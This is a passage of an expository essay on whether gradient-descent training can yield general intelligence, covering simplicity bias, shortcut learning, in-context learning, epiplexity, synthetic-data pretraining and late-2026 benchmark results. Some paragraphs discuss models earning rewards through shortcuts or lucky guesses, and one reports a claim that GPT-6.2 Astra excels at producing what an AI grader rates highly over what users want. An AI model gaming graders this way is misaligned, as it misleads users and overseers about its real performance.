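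Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the share of bad settings among those that fit. In this example, with 10,000 training examples, almost certainly fewer than 1 in 10^45 of the settings that fit would have an error above 10 per cent. So nearly all the parameter settings that fit are good, even though nearly all the functions that fit are bad. Premise 1 relies on the count of functions, but a search through parameters depends on the count of settings.

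The theorem applies only when a narrow network could have produced the labels, which is usually not the case for random labels. It also doesn't make guessing practical, because even in this small example the average number of guesses could be as high as 10^156. Finding a network that fits in a reasonable time still requires a loss whose slope guides the search towards one.

### Parameter space or gradient descent?

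Chiang and colleagues had already tried guess and check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). Buzaglo and colleagues report that the guessed networks generalised as well as ones trained by gradient descent, though only in small experiments. If so, gradient descent quickly finds a network that fits the training data, but the parameter-function map determines what kind of function that network computes.

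In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different loss, and the guessed networks still generalised. When they then replaced the network with one built to have no preference among frequencies, the guessed networks no longer generalised. A high frequency means that the output changes rapidly as the input changes. They conclude that the guessed networks generalise because of how parameters translate into functions, and that the title of the earlier paper wrongly credits the loss.

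Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often gradient descent and random sampling find individual functions. In their seven-bit network, variants of gradient descent found each function that fit the training data about as often as random sampling was estimated to, with some scatter. They used variants because ordinary gradient descent did not reach zero error on the task. Mingard and colleagues cite a later study that found close agreement between the two methods for many datasets and network designs.

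Other researchers think gradient descent matters more. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear models it is biased towards particular solutions. In the earlier example of fitting w × input + b to an input of 2 and an output of 7, every step changes w by twice as much as b, so a search that starts with both at zero ends at w = 2.8 and b = 1.4. Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares (9.8, compared with 10 for the earlier solution of w = 3 and b = 1). There is no reason to expect a random choice among the fitting pairs to favour it. Zhang and colleagues accept that this doesn't explain why some network designs generalise better than others.

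Their own results show how much the design matters. The plain network and Inception had similar numbers of parameters, and both fitted the training images perfectly, but Inception classified 86 per cent of new images correctly and the plain network 52 per cent. Inception's convolutional design suits photographs, a more specific advantage than a preference for simplicity. However, Ebtekar and colleagues note that convolutional networks have since largely given way to designs with less built-in structure.

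The two explanations are compatible. Mingard and colleagues use the parameter-function map to explain why large networks generalise at all, but they treat what makes some generalise better than others as a separate question. They suggest that preferences introduced by gradient descent probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4, and that gradient descent helps networks learn useful features of their data. Nobody can run guess and check on a network of that size, so the method's success in small experiments can't settle how much gradient descent contributes there. But if either explanation is right, premise 1 is wrong, because under either one, training favours functions that generalise on structured data.

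### The preference comes from the design

The preference for simple functions varies with the kind of network. Teney and colleagues gave many kinds of network random parameters, plotted each network's output over a grid of inputs as a greyscale image, and measured the image's complexity. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, virtually every network produced a simple image, however many layers it had and however large its weights were. With tanh or sine waves, extra layers or larger weights made the images much more complex. The number of neurons in a layer made no difference.

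Some standard components of language models, such as residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside the network), pushed networks towards simpler functions. Multiplying internal signals together, which transformers also do, had the opposite effect. When Teney and colleagues swapped components in an untrained GPT-2, the complexity of its output sequences changed mostly in line with the results for small networks. They always chose the most likely next symbol, which itself encourages repetition, so the differences between designs are better evidence than the simplicity of any one sequence.

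Teney and colleagues' network without a preference among frequencies adds up waves, and its parameters set the strength and position of each. With random parameters, its output looks like television static. Gradient descent can train it to fit data, but they report that it is practically useless because it doesn't generalise. So a space of functions much like the one the objector describes is possible, but engineers avoid it.

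An objector could reply that engineers are then responsible for the match between networks and the world. Teney and colleagues partly agree, since they think ReLU and similar components became popular because people kept whatever worked on real data. This explains the match without relying on luck, but it also means that the bias towards simple functions came from a search outside the network, guided by human judgement. The search didn't have to be very precise, though, because ReLU networks are biased towards simple functions over a wide range of depths and weights, and nobody had to design them separately for each task.

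### When the simple function is the wrong one

Teney and colleagues also tested targets that change rapidly. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the answer depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the answer alternate more often. The ReLU network generalised only when the divisor was 10. With 7 and 4, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues adjusted them to favour more complicated functions. Others failed even after adjustment, so matching the complexity of the target isn't enough.

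Parity and remainders both have short rules, but neural networks are biased against both functions because a slight change in the input can change the answer. This bias therefore differs from Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs, and the difference matters for tasks that require exact calculation.

A preference for simplicity can also mislead a network when the data contain a shortcut. In another experiment by Teney and colleagues, each picture showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and during training both the digit and the strength of the colour matched the correct answer. They tested the networks on pictures in which only one of the two still matched. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity had relied on the colour. Networks with a moderate preference learned the digits best, and those with a weaker preference did worse.

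*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that shortcuts are a particular danger on hard problems. Vision took millions of years to evolve, so a trivial solution that appears to work is probably using some superficial feature of the dataset. It may still pass a test on held-out data if those data contain the same shortcut. The paper proposes training a very small network first and treating whatever it learns easily with suspicion.

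Chollet's shortcut rule is a similar criticism of objectives, so these results give premise 3 some support. The network in the colour experiment did what the loss rewarded, and its bias towards simplicity meant it learned the easier of two ways to score well. Better data can remove a particular shortcut, as randomly coloured bands would have done here, but someone has to notice the shortcut first.

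Preferring simple functions also doesn't mean preferring intelligent ones. With no data, the neuron in the hand count most often computes "always yes" or "always no", which are about as unintelligent as functions can be. Training moves a network away from such functions only when they fail to fit the examples. The preference for simplicity favours a general method over a list of tricks only when the tricks needed to fit all the data would take longer to describe, in the network's terms, than the method.

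## Whether structure in data and rewards leads to general abilities

What a network must learn to score well depends on both the objective and the data. Under Premise 3 of the objection, a fixed objective rewards something narrower than intelligence, so even a perfect search would find the wrong thing. Next-word prediction is the most important case to examine because it is the main objective used to train language models.

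### What predicting text rewards

The rule for scoring predictions is simple, but predicting text well can take many skills. A model has to multiply to continue "17 × 24 =" and translate to continue a half-finished translation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery that is about to name the culprit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes him and adds that the mystery's writer need not have solved the case. The writer may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues, whereas anyone predicting the name has to work backwards from the clues. Predicting a text can therefore require skills that its writer did not need.

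They tested a simple version of this with sequences of 512 symbols, drawn from a set of eight. Each sequence had its own random table, which gave the probability of each symbol following each of the others. The network was given the table with some entries hidden, and then had to predict the sequence. To predict well, it had to use the visible entries and estimate the hidden ones from earlier parts of the sequence. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both. Estimating frequencies is a modest skill, but the network learned it even though the program that generated the sequences only looked up probabilities in the full table.

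The reward for a particular skill can be very small. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model raises the probability it gives the right token from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss on that token falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15 bits. But if only one token in 10,000 depends on the skill, the average loss falls by about 0.0003 bits per token, which someone watching only the average would probably miss.

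Training still rewards the skill, however. In a trillion tokens, 100 million would depend on it, and the improvement would save about 317 million bits in total. A batch of a million tokens would contain about 100 such tokens. Whether the model learns the skill depends on whether those tokens push the parameters in a consistent direction, which the average loss does not show.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much larger a predictor's error can be on one source of data than on average. Suppose a predictor is trained on sequences from many sources, and its average loss on a whole sequence is η bits above the lowest possible. Its extra prediction error is at most a constant times η when averaged over the sources in their training proportions, but it can be as large as a constant times η/w on a single source that supplies a share w of the training sequences.

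The proof involves deliberately damaging a predictor. For example, suppose a good predictor of bit strings is altered along one continuation of an opening that only one sequence in 10,000 has. Along that continuation, its next 100 predictions are replaced with 50/50 odds. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss on average, and only one sequence in 10,000 has the opening, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits. But on a source that always produces this opening and continuation, the predictor now does no better than chance for 100 steps.

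A low average loss therefore doesn't guarantee any particular rare ability, though the proof doesn't show that gradient descent neglects rare tasks this badly. Li and Teng also show that if no source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most a constant times log C + Cη. Engineers can keep C small by adding examples of rare tasks to the training data, but they have to know which tasks will matter.

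### Changing the data and keeping the objective

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, is not an explicit part of the training objective. It matters for general intelligence because it lets a model handle some unfamiliar tasks without new training.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. They used 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A transformer saw eight drawings, each followed by its label, and had to label a ninth. In the basic set-up, every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could have memorised the labels and ignored the eight examples.

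To find out whether the network used the examples, Chan and colleagues showed it four labelled drawings of each of two characters it had never seen. They randomly chose which character to label 0 and which to label 1, so the network could only tell how to label the ninth drawing by looking at the examples.

They then varied the training data while keeping the objective the same. The network learned to use the examples only if the data was bursty and contained many characters, each of them rare. Bursty means that the character the network had to label often appeared several times among the examples. In-context learning improved when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotating and flipping the drawings brought it to 12,800. Giving each character several possible labels, and using one of them consistently within a sequence, also helped. So did more varied drawings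 of each character, apparently because they made memorising harder.

Ordinary language has similar properties. Most words are rare, but a rare name that appears in an article will probably appear again soon. Many words also change meaning with context.

In most of these experiments, networks that were better at using the examples were worse at remembering labels. Some learned to use the examples early in training and later lost the ability. A network could do both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare. The balance was best when the hundredth most common character appeared about a hundredth as often as the most common one, roughly as words do in many languages. Even then, the network never memorised the rare characters.

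The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, did not learn to use the examples even with the same data and a similar number of parameters.

These results suggest that an objective alone doesn't determine how general the resulting ability will be. Depending on the data, optimising the same objective led either to memorisation or to a procedure that worked on new characters. That procedure was still narrow, because it only matched drawings to labels.

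### A test for shortcuts

A sceptic can reply that a network often has an easier way to predict well than learning a general method. It may learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. The networks that relied on a coloured band instead of the digit beside it had learned a shortcut. To detect one, researchers need a test on which the shortcut and the general method give different answers.

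Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, designed an experiment in which they could calculate both sets of answers exactly. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 examples, each made of eight input numbers and an output. To get the output, they multiplied each input number by the corresponding number in w, summed the results and added a little random noise. The network had to predict the output for each new set of inputs. They varied how many different lists appeared in training.

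There are two natural strategies. The shortcut is to remember every w from training and use the ones that best fit the examples. The general method is ridge regression, a standard statistical technique that can estimate any w. Suppose w is a single number, and its only values in training were 1 and 3. In the new examples, an input of 1 gives 5 and an input of 2 gives 10, so w is 5. For an input of 3, the shortcut uses 3, the closest value from training, and predicts 9. Ridge regression predicts about 14.3, slightly below the correct answer of 15, because it allows for noise and favours smaller values of w.

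With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the shortcut, doing almost as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. Anyone who had tested it only on fresh examples of the training tasks would have concluded that it had learned regression.

The network's predictions moved towards those of ridge regression as the number of tasks increased, with the clearest change between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more examples of each task made the network behave more like the shortcut, while above it they made the network behave more like ridge regression, including on tasks it had never seen.

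In this experiment, premise 3 is right about the objective. The shortcut always has the lowest possible training loss, because its list contains exactly the tasks that appear in training. The network learned the general method only because it did not fully minimise the loss. Raventós and colleagues found that the network needed more training tasks to learn the general method when it had more layers, wider layers, or tasks with more hidden numbers. It needed fewer when training penalised large parameters.

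The threshold appeared in the same place whether Raventós and colleagues added data through larger batches or longer training, which suggests that the general method was not just a lucky result of imperfect training. A natural explanation is that memorising requires storing more information as the number of tasks grows. A list of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 numbers, while the formula for ridge regression stays the same however many tasks there are. A network biased towards simple functions would therefore tend to use the formula, even though the list scores slightly better. This explanation also implies that a larger network may need more varied data before it uses the formula instead of memorising.

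In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained several types of network on 15 tasks, including arithmetic and reversing strings, using sequences of 256 symbols. Transformers did best at that length but failed to generalise to sequences of 1,024 symbols. In another experiment, each symbol depended on a varying number of earlier ones. A large transformer matched the best possible predictor at 256 symbols but again failed at 1,024. Good performance at the training length was therefore weak evidence that these networks had learned rules that work at any length.

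### How much there is to learn from a dataset

Varied data can push a network towards general methods, but variety alone is not enough. Coin tosses are as varied as data can be, and a network learns little from them. Goldblum and colleagues showed that real data have much shorter descriptions than random data. But a sequence that only repeats 01 has an even shorter description, and a network learns little from that too. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is low for both coin tosses and the repeating sequence.

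The idea is to describe a dataset in two parts. The first is a program P that gives a probability for every possible dataset. The second is whatever P leaves unpredictable, measured by its log loss on the data X. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The epiplexity is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy is the average log loss of P*. Suppose one program of 1,000 bits has a loss of 900,000 bits on some text, and another of 50,000 bits has a loss of 600,000. The longer program has the smaller total, 650,000 bits instead of 901,000. If no other program does better, the text has an epiplexity of 50,000 bits. For a million coin tosses, a very short program that gives every outcome the same probability does as well as any other, so nearly all the information is entropy.

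Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their rougher method adds up, over all the training tokens, how far the loss is above its final value. If the loss starts at 5 bits per token and falls steadily to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. A more rigorous method usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods give mostly the same ranking of datasets by structure.

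The time limit matters because the same data can look random to an observer with little time to compute and orderly to one with more. Finzi and colleagues show this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value using only its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The researchers gave a network a random row of 64 cells and trained it to predict the row after 48 steps.

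| Rule | What it produces | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A regular, repeating pattern | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparent randomness | High | Low |
| 54 | A mixture of order and unpredictability | Medium | High |

The network soon learned everything there was to learn from rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, its loss kept falling as it trained for longer. All three rules are equally short, and in all three a cell depends only on its neighbours. So even if the physical world runs on simple laws in which each part affects only nearby parts, we have to look at the data those laws produce to tell whether a network can learn to predict it.

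Another experiment with rule 54 shows how a limited computer may need to learn more than a powerful one. Small shapes move along the row and collide, and a network can roughly predict the outcome by learning how these shapes behave. Given enough computing power, a network that wrote out the intermediate rows did better than one that predicted the final row directly. It had probably learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, because the network no longer needed to model how the shapes behave.

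Holloway's point that running a deterministic program cannot increase net information does not apply to epiplexity, because an observer with limited time cannot repeat a long computation.

The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on records of chess games in two formats. One format listed the moves and then the final position, which a network could work out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to predict moves that would lead to it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity.

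They then gave both networks further training on two other tasks. The networks did about equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was better at judging which side was ahead. Both had learned from the same games with the same objective, so the format seems to have affected how useful the network's knowledge was for another task. Only one of the two tests showed a difference, which fits Finzi and colleagues' warning that epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, not whether that structure will be useful for a given task.

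Among natural data, they found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games, and the least in small photographs. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable pixel detail. This may help explain why training on text has led to a wider range of abilities than training on images, though the three collections differ in many other ways.

### Whether people have to supply the structure

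People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so one could object that any intelligence in the models comes from the writers and that optimisation only copied it. Researchers have tested how much a network can learn without human-written text by training it on the outputs of random programs.

Random programs often produce outputs with patterns because they contain loops and reuse earlier results, whereas each value of a random function is independent of the others. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains the difference with two monkeys, one typing random bits at a typewriter and one typing random programs at a computer. To produce 01 fifty times, the first monkey must get all 100 bits right. If a 30-bit program prints the same string, the second monkey needs to get only those 30 bits right, which is about 10²¹ times as likely.

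Bloem argues that the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply if a computation and a source of randomness produced the data. This is still an assumption about the world, but a very broad one. He passed random characters through networks with random parameters and trained a transformer on the output. The transformer predicted six simple datasets better than chance without training on them, and larger models did better. On some of the datasets, it also beat a standard method that predicts each symbol from up to five preceding symbols.

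Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had earlier trained transformers on the outputs of random programs in a tiny language with seven instructions. Every program was valid, and could run for up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. The training made the transformers slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks mentioned above. Most random programs are uninteresting, but choosing instructions with unequal probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They also point out that random programs, unlike text written by people, may not resemble the tasks people care about.

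Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained a second network to choose the programs. Both networks are transformers that start with random parameters. In each round:

1. The generator writes a set of programs.
2. A computer runs them, and each prints a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255.
3. The learner takes one step of gradient descent on predicting these sequences, and the generator receives a reward for programs that help the learner make progress.

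Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can achieve this by printing random bytes. They instead compare the gradient from a program's output with the direction in which the learner's parameters have been moving, and give a high reward if the output would move the parameters further in that direction. Output that the learner already predicts gives almost no gradient, and random bytes give gradients unrelated to that direction, so neither earns a high reward.

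They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its loss L on each kind of data fell as the amount of computation C rose, following the formula

L = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the limit that the loss L approaches, A is a constant, and α determines how fast the loss falls. If α were 0.1, each doubling of computation would remove about 7 per cent of the remaining gap between L and E. The measured values of α were similar to those other researchers have reported for training directly on natural data. But Cowsik and colleagues expect E to be higher without natural data, so predictions could improve at a similar rate and still be less accurate.

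Choosing the programs made a large difference. The loss fell much more slowly when Cowsik and colleagues instead drew programs from a fixed distribution that favoured short ones. Training on an artificial grammar worked better than self-play for text and computer code, but worse for images, music and speech. One would expect this if the grammar supplied the kind of structure that language has.

The learner also developed in-context learning. After enough examples, it almost always correctly reversed strings, simulated a stack (a simple form of memory) and recalled which items belonged together. It improved at addition in stages, first guessing common bytes and then copying earlier ones. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the answer's binary digits right, and after about eight it got the upper half right too. Networks trained on the fixed distribution showed little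 sign of learning from examples.

This is good evidence that networks can learn some of what they usually learn from human data from other sources, but it does not show that they can gain general intelligence that way. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and adding numbers or reversing strings are small tasks. Cowsik and colleagues also chose the reward after comparing several on a small scale, and used the learner's loss on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. No amount of this training could teach a network who won an election, because the programs don't depend on that fact. The researchers suggest using such training alongside natural data, since facts about a particular world have to come from that world.

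For language, natural text still seems hard to improve on as training data. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a method of searching for short programs whose output prepares a transformer for other tasks, and treats it as well established that such preparation can help. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that this helped when natural text was scarce and the preparation used extra computation. But when total computation was the same, training on natural text alone did as well or better in every case. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text, training on them several times worked better than any of the artificial data tested.

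### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Engineers can reward correct final answers automatically when a program can check them, as with calculations or code that must pass tests. Training on such rewards goes beyond imitation, because a model can earn them with a method nobody has written down. But it may only make the model more reliable at using abilities it already has.

Researchers can test this by giving the original model many attempts at the same problem. Suppose it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts before reinforcement learning and nine times in ten afterwards. With 5,000 attempts, the original model would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once, so in this case the training made an existing solution more common.

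However, a correct answer after many attempts is not always evidence of ability. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, random guessing will almost certainly find it within 1,000 attempts. A fair comparison would also have to check the reasoning or use problems whose answers are very hard to guess.

Making existing behaviour more common can also lead to new abilities. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right only one time in ten. It will solve a ten-step problem about once in ten billion attempts, so it would almost never be rewarded for solving one. But it solves one-step problems often enough to learn from the rewards. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the ten-step problem about 35 per cent of the time. Training rewarded only answers that the model could already produce, yet the model can now solve problems that it almost never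 solved before. This works only if there are short problems to practise on and the long problems use the same steps.

The generator in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment went through something similar, although it was rewarded for helping the learner, not for correct answers. It started close to the fixed distribution of random programs. By round 512 it had written programs that print the Fibonacci numbers (where each number is the sum of the two before it) and sequences based on squares and cubes, all within the limits of a byte. Cowsik and colleagues found no programs that did any of these things among 164 million drawn from the fixed distribution. They estimate that the first of each kind would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to appear.

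All training selects from the settings that a network's parameters can take, and one could say that training only selected those programs in this sense, since each had some chance of appearing from the start. The generator also learned from stored copies of successful programs, and the learner trained on mutated versions that the generator could copy, so reinforcement learning may not be the only reason the generator produced them.

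A model can also earn rewards for checked answers through shortcuts. A checker that tests only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. On a large and varied set of problems, a sound method should earn more on average than guessing. But a faulty method that happens to work on all the training problems would earn just as much as the sound one, so the reward would not favour either. Engineers also cannot write a reliable checker for many things people do, such as giving a friend good advice.

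## What systems trained this way can do by late 2026

The leading language models are far larger than the networks in the experiments described so far. Companies train them by gradient descent, first to predict text and then to earn rewards, so their abilities are the most direct evidence on the objection. To count against the objection, a system has to do well at many different tasks, since Deep Blue was excellent at only one game. Some of those tasks have to be unlike the ones in its training, because a large network can memorise a great deal. If people supplied the hard parts of a solution, the success is weaker evidence of what optimisation can do.

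### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar turn-based games. It comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzles. The games need only very basic knowledge, but nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores of newer models as of early December, shown in the table as percentages.

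| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2 | – |

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. With the standard harness, it retains only the notes it selects to carry forward. With the adapter, it also retains its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it gets long.

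ARC Prize also tested Astra at different levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum. With the adapter, it already scored 98.4 per cent at medium effort. This suggests that Astra could work out the games but kept losing its reasoning on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its record.

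The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it treats them all alike. The adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember their thinking from one move to the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that Astra's top score relied on software unavailable to rival developers. However, Gemini's scores show a similar gap, and the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, manages memory and gives no hints about the games.

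Memorisation is a poor explanation for these results. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Without any change to its parameters, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to Live Science, ARC Prize warns that closed, deterministic puzzles, in which the same action always has the same result, lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

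Counting actions also leaves out any experience the player had before the game. That experience matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, and a company could train a model on thousands of similar games of its own making. Results on an older test, ARC-AGI-2, suggest how far specialised training can go. In each of its puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from a few solved examples. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. A network that small can't hold much general knowledge, so it probably owed most of its score to training on puzzles of this kind.

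The best entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25 per cent on the private leaderboard, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. According to its makers' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system inferred the rules of unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples and had no internet access. The system did generalise to new puzzles, but its makers had built it for this contest.

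### Mathematics and professional work

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that Astra had scored 97.6 per cent.

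The later figure is for a corrected set of 43 problems, because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can't account for the rise. Even if they had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, solving 5 per cent of the full tier would mean solving only about 9 per cent of the remaining problems.

People have also announced AI-assisted proofs of famous open problems, which would be more impressive because nobody knew the answers. Faisal mentions a proof that OpenAI reported for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In *수백 년 된 난제들이 무너진다…2026년은 특이점의 원년일까?*, An Hye-min reports for the South Korean broadcaster SBS that mathematicians are turning to AI for help understanding such enormous proofs. Until experts have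 independently checked the proofs, the FrontierMath scores are better evidence.

The leading models are not equally good at everything. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. That gap is less than three months of progress, since Epoch estimates that the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On tests of this kind, the leading models' abilities seem to be rising together.

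IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports test results for office work in law, finance, consulting and design. One benchmark requires a model to find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of its questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Astra would get about 91 per cent right on any one attempt. In a benchmark of legal assignments, a single invented citation reduces the main score for that assignment to zero, and OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, so they are weaker evidence of performance than ARC Prize's tests, but they do show how many kinds of work one model can attempt.

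### Long tasks and judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long a human expert takes over each task. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One can write such a curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of ten-hour tasks and about 89 per cent of five-hour ones.

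By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, and METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. In November it published results from a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

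OpenAI's records of its own research show weaker performance. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. With a horizon of 40 hours and β equal to 1, the formula predicts a completion rate between 83 and 91 per cent for the longer tasks.

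The entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts are misleading, because tests favour clear-cut tasks that a program can judge, while real work is much messier. This plausibly explains at least part of the gap. OpenAI's figures are also imperfect, since its staff may give agents harder tasks as the models improve. The success rates have still risen quickly, from 23 and 13 per cent in March.

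Tasks that require judgement are harder still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks that METR included. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America also reports METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal says no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both describe models as clearly weaker at this work than at coding.

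Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way. Two cases can't establish a rate of failure, and companies have since released stronger models. But the results show that an agent can carry out experiments without producing research that experts accept.

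Working out what somebody wants also takes judgement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles greatly to understand what its user wants. If he is right, this is the kind of gap between measure and goal that we would expect from premise 3. His evidence is mostly his own experience and other users' reactions, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs or whether the training reward caused it.

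### Have these systems refuted the objection?

One reading is that these systems have refuted the objection for a wide range of abilities. If the objection were right, training could produce such abilities only by an improbable accident. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each trained models that do well on unfamiliar games, and scores on many benchmarks have risen steadily. The three companies' successes are not independent, because they use similar methods and much of the same public text. But the objection implies that no such method could work reliably, so these successes still count against it.

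The results count most heavily against premises 1 and 2. Success on the training tasks carries over to new games, which would not happen if functions that generalise were scattered at random among those that merely fit the data. Training also produces gradual improvement across many tests, so the score must give some direction well before the search is nearly finished. Premise 3 holds up better. The systems are excellent when a program can check the answer and much weaker when nobody can define success exactly, which suggests that their abilities depend on which scores engineers know how to write.

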